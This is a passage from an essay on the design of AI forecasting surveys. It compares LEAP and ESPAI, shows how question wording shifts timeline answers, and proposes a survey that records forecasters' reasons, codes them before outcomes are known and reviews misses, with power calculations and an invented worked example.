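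The Forecasting Research Institute corrected three passages in its report after talking to titotal. The corrections fixed the description but couldn't fix the data, because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

The institute asked about the panel because people in 2030 may not agree on which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress would have no clear answer to score. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, also argued that asking a stubborn person what their peers will say can be more useful than asking for that person's own view. He did not think this question, one of 18, changed the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this, but pointed out that someone who expects a well-informed panel and someone who expects a panel of random guessers could give the same answer while disagreeing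 completely about AI.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard considered very unlikely. Panelists had no slower option, so someone who expected AI progress to stall and someone who expected it to continue steadily might both have chosen "slow". Their answers would then not show one of the most important disagreements between models of progress.

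titotal recommends asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then what the panel will most often choose or what share will agree with them if progress really is rapid. Organizers could score the later answers in 2030, while the first would tell readers what the experts believe now.

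## How to design an AI forecasting survey that learns from its misses

LEAP asks forecasters for their reasons, and ESPAI tests how a question's wording changes the answers. To trace its misses to particular beliefs, a survey would have to do both and take further steps that neither survey takes now.

### What LEAP and ESPAI collect

| | LEAP | ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public | 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 |
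| Timing | Every month, with the same panel | Four surveys since 2016, with no fixed panel |
| Typical time | 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters | About a quarter of an hour |
| Pay per survey | $167 for experts, plus prizes | About $50 |
| Reasons | A written rationale for each question | Some free-response questions, but the timeline forecasts are only numbers |

Each monthly wave of LEAP has five or six questions. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales, according to Tetlock and Karger. The public wrote about 1.1 million of those words, and the experts wrote 460,000, averaging 92 per rationale. People and language models grade the rationales, and the best ones win prizes. The organizers keep the grading criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the graders.

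A LEAP rationale is plain text, so panelists decide whether to mention a theory, a calculation or a counterargument. If someone doesn't mention chips, a reviewer can't tell whether that person expects plenty of chips or ran out of time. The organizers plan to score forecasts, show panelists their own accuracy and repeat old questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to find the most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. That would help readers decide whom to trust, but the published plans don't include a structured review of why particular forecasts missed.

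ESPAI is stronger on experiments. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let the organizers try several versions of the same question. They also pretest questions by having people think aloud while answering, a low-effort way to catch misreadings like the one that spoiled LEAP's question about "rapid" progress. LEAP had to drop another question, about AI in school lessons, because so many people misunderstood it.

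ESPAI provides little evidence about why its forecasts change. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Without the researchers' reasons, a reader can't tell whether they now expect faster progress or think the milestones require less progress.

### How wording moves ESPAI's dates

The 2023 survey asked about full automation in two ways. In one version, machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, people could build machines to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply. ESPAI also used two answer formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts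 of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Milestone | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

When ESPAI asks for probabilities, the forecast time until AI has a 50% chance of being able to do the tasks doubles from 20 years to 40. ESPAI assigned the question formats at random, so the format must have caused most of that difference.

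The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, combines the two formats and puts the 50% date at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a teacher and remember parts of the job they would otherwise overlook. If full automation arrived in 2050, the task date would look excellent and the occupation date terrible, although both came from the same population of researchers.

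Organizers can also change a forecast after collecting it. ESPAI's earlier analyses fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the curve changed to 99.98%. Adamczewski's analysis combines tasks and occupations, uses more flexible curves and takes medians instead of averages, which gives a 50% date of 2073.

A reviewer therefore needs the exact wording each person saw and the raw answers they gave. It would also help to show a few respondents both formats. Someone who answers "20 years" and then gives only a 30% chance within 20 years could see the contradiction and say which answer they believe. ESPAI shows each person only one format to avoid confusion, so this would work better as a small side study.

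### A proposed design and its evidence

The design below combines the tools from earlier sections. The evidence for them is uneven, and nobody has tested the whole package.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. State the rival models and their predictions. | Proposal. |
| 2. Agree on how to judge the causes of a miss. | Official economic forecasters do this, but nobody has measured the benefit. |
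| 3. Ask for a forecast and the beliefs behind it. | Mixed. Counter-reasons improved calibration in one set of experiments, and splitting helps with some large quantities. The rest is a proposal. |
| 4. Freeze the record. | Strong evidence that people misremember their forecasts. |
| 5. Code the reasons before anyone knows the outcome. | Indirect. Outcomes bias people's judgments of decisions. |
| 6. Review hits as well as misses. | One experiment with soldiers, none with forecasters. |
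| 7. Return results to the same people and ask again. | Calibration feedback improves calibration. Outcomes alone teach little. |
| 8. Randomly require some of these steps. | A standard method, which the Good Judgment Project used for training and accountability. |

Before the survey opens, the organizers ask supporters of each model of progress to write down what it predicts for every planned question, as probabilities for the same set of ranges. If the predictions are nearly the same, the question won't help tell the models apart, and the organizers can replace it. Supporters of the same model may also find that they disagree about what it predicts, which is much more useful to learn before the outcome is known than after.

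LEAP's organizers plan to work in the opposite order. They will collect forecasts, use statistics to group people who answer alike, and then read each group's rationales to identify "schools of thought". This could reveal models that nobody had thought to list. But people can give the same number for opposite reasons, as panelists did about spending on AI companies, and grouping by numbers would put them together.

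Recruitment should also change, so that enough respondents rely on each model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That is a serious problem for a survey that reports what experts believe on average, but one that compares models can tolerate an unrepresentative sample if it meets this condition.

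The organizers also publish their rules for judging a miss:

- the order in which reviewers check the five possible causes
- a data source for each component number, and a backup in case it disappears
- a way to divide the miss when several numbers were wrong
- the outside events, such as a war over Taiwan, that the forecasts assume won't happen

The survey needs a rule for dividing a miss among the numbers behind the forecast, because two corrections can each seem to explain most of it, as they did for Bio Anchors. One option is to correct each number alone, then correct all the numbers except that one, and report both results.

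**The form.** Each respondent gives:

1. a probability, or a middle estimate and an 80% range
2. the model they relied on most, from a list that includes "other" and "none"
3. two to four component numbers and the calculation that connects them
4. the strongest reason they might be wrong, how likely it is, and what they would forecast if it were true
5. something they might observe within a year that would change the forecast, and the new number they would give

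The form calculates a total from the components and shows it to the respondent, who can then give a different final answer. The form records both numbers because the difference between them is the respondent's judgment, which a reviewer might otherwise mistake for part of the model. The Bank of England has the same difficulty with its staff's manual adjustments.

LEAP's experts now spend about eight minutes on each question, and the full form might take fifteen. A wave with two full questions and two ordinary ones would take about 46 minutes, close to the present length, but would have one or two fewer questions.

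The organizers store the question's text and any background figures they gave, along with the answers. In LEAP's question about AI at work, for example, respondents saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, which came from an early version of a research paper. A later version implies about 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the first figure but 4.4 times the second. A reviewer who had only the corrected baseline would conclude that the experts had expected much slower growth than they probably did.

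Organizers should add corrections without overwriting the original record, and keep questions that went wrong. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for forecasts about politics, leaving resolved and annulled questions on the page so readers can see the complete record.

**Coding and review.** Soon after each wave closes, two people separately read each rationale and note the forecaster's model and the main belief behind it. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so it can't influence their coding. LEAP's experts write about 150,000 words per wave, which takes roughly ten hours to read, and coding would take longer. A language model could code the rationales first, as GPT-4o did for the Good Judgment Project, and people could then check a random sample.

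The coders should work from the original text. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of one LEAP wave gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment isn't a neutral critic, because it sells superforecasters' forecasts and the dispute was about whether AI will soon beat superforecasters. But readers can settle such a dispute much more easily with the original answers.

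Some raw agreement between coders is luck. A standard correction is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of the rationales and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. If κ is close to zero for a category such as "relied on computing power", the organizers should improve the form before drawing lessons from that category.

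Once a question resolves, reviewers examine the largest misses and a random selection of the other forecasts. They send each respondent the result, a calibration report covering many questions, and that person's earlier record. The survey then asks a similar question again. Respondents should give the new forecast before they look back at the old one, so that the old one doesn't anchor them, and then say which belief changed.

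LEAP's first repeated question shows what that last step would add. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be as important as electricity rose from 38% to 53%. Asking these experts directly what had changed could have explained the shift.

### One record from start to finish

This example is invented. The question is what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in December 2028. In one model, use follows capability closely, while in the other, practical obstacles slow adoption, above all employers' reluctance to let AI agents work unattended.

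The respondent splits the forecast into four numbers:

hours assisted = AI users × [permitted × hours with agents + (1 − permitted) × hours without]

"AI users" is the share of work done by people who use AI, and "permitted" is the share of those users whose employers allow unattended agents. The last two numbers are the shares of users' working hours that AI assists, with and without agents.

| Date | Entry |
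|---|---|
| January 2027: organizers | The capability model gives a 48% chance that "permitted" will be between 40% and 60%. The obstacles model gives 8%. |
| February 2027: forecast | 10%, with an 80% range of 6% to 14%. |
| Model | Practical obstacles. |
| Components | 50% × (20% × 50% + 80% × 12.5%) = 10%. |
| Main reason | "Employers took years to approve earlier kinds of software." |
| Strongest reason against | "Staff may use agents without asking, and employers may approve them afterward." The chance is 15%, and the forecast would then be 16%. |
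| Would change the forecast | "Permitted" above 30% by January 2028. New forecast: 14%. |
| March 2027: coding | Both coders write "employers will approve agents slowly". |
| January 2028: asked again | "Permitted" is 35%. The respondent now forecasts 13%. |
| January 2029: outcome | 16.5%, outside the original range. |

The reviewers first confirm that the arithmetic is right and that the question measured what the respondent thought it did. They then look up the true components, which give 55% × (50% × 50% + 50% × 10%) = 16.5%. Three of the four inputs were wrong, and the error in "permitted" mattered most. Correcting only "permitted" raises the original forecast from 10% to 15.6%. Correcting only the other two gives 9.9%, with "permitted" still at 20%, because their errors almost cancel out.

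That shows where the forecast missed but not why. The formula only multiplies shares together, so it would reproduce any outcome once someone filled in the true numbers. The explanation has to come from the respondent's reason for the 20%, which the coders had recorded two years earlier. The respondent expected employers to approve agents as slowly as they had approved other software, but employers approved agents faster.

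The result also favors the capability model over the other model by a factor of 6 (48 ÷ 8), so a reader who started at 50% on each should now be 86% sure of the capability model, at least on this question. If forty other respondents also expected slow approval, their misses wouldn't make the evidence forty times stronger, because they all depend on the same fact about employers.

Suppose the reviewers also find that staff had used agents without asking. The respondent's forecast for that case was 16%, which was almost exactly right. So the respondent understood what would follow from unauthorized use but may have underestimated its probability. One case can't show whether the 15% they gave it was too low, but a pattern across many such answers could.

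The randomly selected hits include a forecast of 16.8%. The forecaster assumed that AI users would do 80% of the work and that AI would assist 21% of their hours. The true figures were 55% and 30%, so two large errors canceled out.

### Testing the survey's own tools

Organizers could also use a survey with this design to test whether rationales and postmortems are worth the effort. The simplest test is to randomly assign half the panel to write rationales, or half to review their past forecasts, and compare the two groups' accuracy on later questions.

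*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations of forecasters' accuracy.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 |
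| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.18 | 485 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Splitting LEAP's 339 experts into two groups would put about 170 in each, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the typical person in the better group would beat 62% of the other group. If 23% of the experts dropped out, as happened between LEAP's first and second waves, the groups would shrink to about 130 and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 0.35 standard deviations.

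The real benefit is probably smaller than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the XPT. The estimated benefit of the Good Judgment Project's training was closer to 0.1. If a LEAP experiment found no effect, it would therefore rule out only a very large effect of rationales on accuracy, which few people expected.

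ESPAI's size would help, because a comparison between two halves of its 2024 sample could detect a difference of 0.14. The organizers would have to add several questions that resolve within a year and ask a random half of respondents to explain their answers, which is a lot to fit into 15 minutes.

**Shared questions.** These calculations treat each forecaster's score as separate evidence. But everyone answers the same questions, and whether a tool helps may depend on the questions. Suppose writing counter-reasons makes people more cautious. Their scores would then improve when the outcome is a surprise and worsen when the expected outcome occurs. With only a few questions, one or two surprises could decide the experiment's result.

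If the tool's effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

2 ÷ n + τ² ÷ J

where J is the number of independent questions. Adding people shrinks only the first part. Suppose τ is 0.5. With 170 people in each group and six questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.65. Even an unlimited number of people would lower it only to 0.57. With forty questions and the original 170 people, it falls to 0.38.

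Forty questions about AI may provide less evidence than forty independent questions, because their answers can depend on the same developments. Only a few of the 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored were about AI, and the same progress in language models drove most of those results. An organizer who wants to test rationales and postmortems should ask about chips, laws, prices and public opinion as well as benchmark scores, and should run the test for more than one year.

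**Randomizing by question.** The survey can test rationales better by having everyone write them for a random half of their questions. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the difference in skill. If a person's scores on the two halves correlate at 0.5, then 340 people can detect a difference of about 0.15, before allowing for people answering the same questions. The habit of writing reasons might carry over to the other half, which would hide some of the benefit. Organizers have to assign reviews of past forecasts by person instead, because a lesson from one question is supposed to carry over to the next.

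Asking only half the forecasters for rationales would leave half the forecasts unexplained. A compromise is to have everyone write a rationale, some before forecasting and others after their forecast is final. This keeps a full record and still tests whether writing first improves the forecast.

None of these experiments measures whether the field learns which model was wrong. To test this, the organizers could invent records that each contain a known mistake, such as a wrong input or a misread question, and mix them with real ones. Some reviewers would see only the forecast and the outcome, while others would see the whole record. If the second group doesn't find many more of the planted mistakes, the longer form isn't worth the extra effort. This test needs only a few dozen reviewers and doesn't require waiting for forecasts to resolve, so it would be a sensible first step.

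### Practical objections

Busy experts may not fill in a longer form. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 a year but still lost 23% of them after one wave, though only 4% after the next. By contrast, 95% of the people who started the much shorter ESPAI in 2023 reached its last page. More money might help. At LEAP's current rate of about $227 an hour, another fifteen minutes from all 339 experts would cost around $19,000 per wave. Organizers could also give each person the full form only every second or third month.

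Dropout can bias the randomized test as well as shrink its sample. If the least careful people quit when they have to write reviews, those who remain will look more accurate even if the reviews taught them nothing. The organizers should keep asking the people who quit for forecasts without reviews, and compare everyone assigned to write reviews with everyone who wasn't.

Some respondents surely choose a number by instinct and invent the reasons afterward. The form can't prevent this, but it can help reviewers detect some cases. A respondent who claims to rely on spending on chips should change the forecast when spending turns out much higher than expected. If the forecast never changes, spending probably wasn't the real reason. An invented reason can still be useful, because reviewers can check a claim such as "employers will approve agents slowly" whether or not it produced the forecast.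 They can just be less confident that it explains the miss.

Putting names on forecasts might make people defend them harder, as many of Tetlock's political experts defended theirs. Organizers could publish each forecaster's record under a permanent number, so that readers can follow it without knowing whose it is. Tetlock and Karger say that LEAP is already looking for privacy-preserving ways to display rationales. Anonymity could also make the answers more candid. Twenty of LEAP's experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and they may not want their employers to read what they think will go wrong. But readers then couldn't take into account what they know about the forecaster.

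Prizes for good rationales also give people a reason to let a chatbot write them. The resulting rationale may be well argued but have nothing to do with how the person chose the number. If many respondents use the same chatbot for the forecast too, the survey will count one opinion many times. Organizers could ask people to disclose their use of AI, but this would identify only those who answer honestly. They could also have the leading AI systems fill in the same form and check which human answers look suspiciously similar to the AI answers. Bright Line Watch keeps human and AI forecasts separate by publishing the AI systems' forecasts and rationales under the systems' own names, next to the experts' medians. Short interviews with a random sample of respondents would be harder to fake. They can also bring out more detail than a text box, as the Forecasting Research Institute's interview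 with Dan Mayland did.

The hardest objection to answer is that the lessons will come too late. LEAP's organizers expect much better evidence on accuracy when questions resolve in 2027 and 2030, but by then the AI systems people had in mind will be long out of date. The form therefore asks for something that could change the forecast within a year. In the invented record, the January 2028 figure showed, eleven months before the question resolved, that employers were moving faster than expected.

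Organizers can learn some lessons without knowing the outcome. Outdated baselines caused problems in the AI Digest survey's questions about Cybench and revenue, and in LEAP's questions about time horizons and work hours. An organizer who noticed this in one wave could check every baseline before the next wave a month later.
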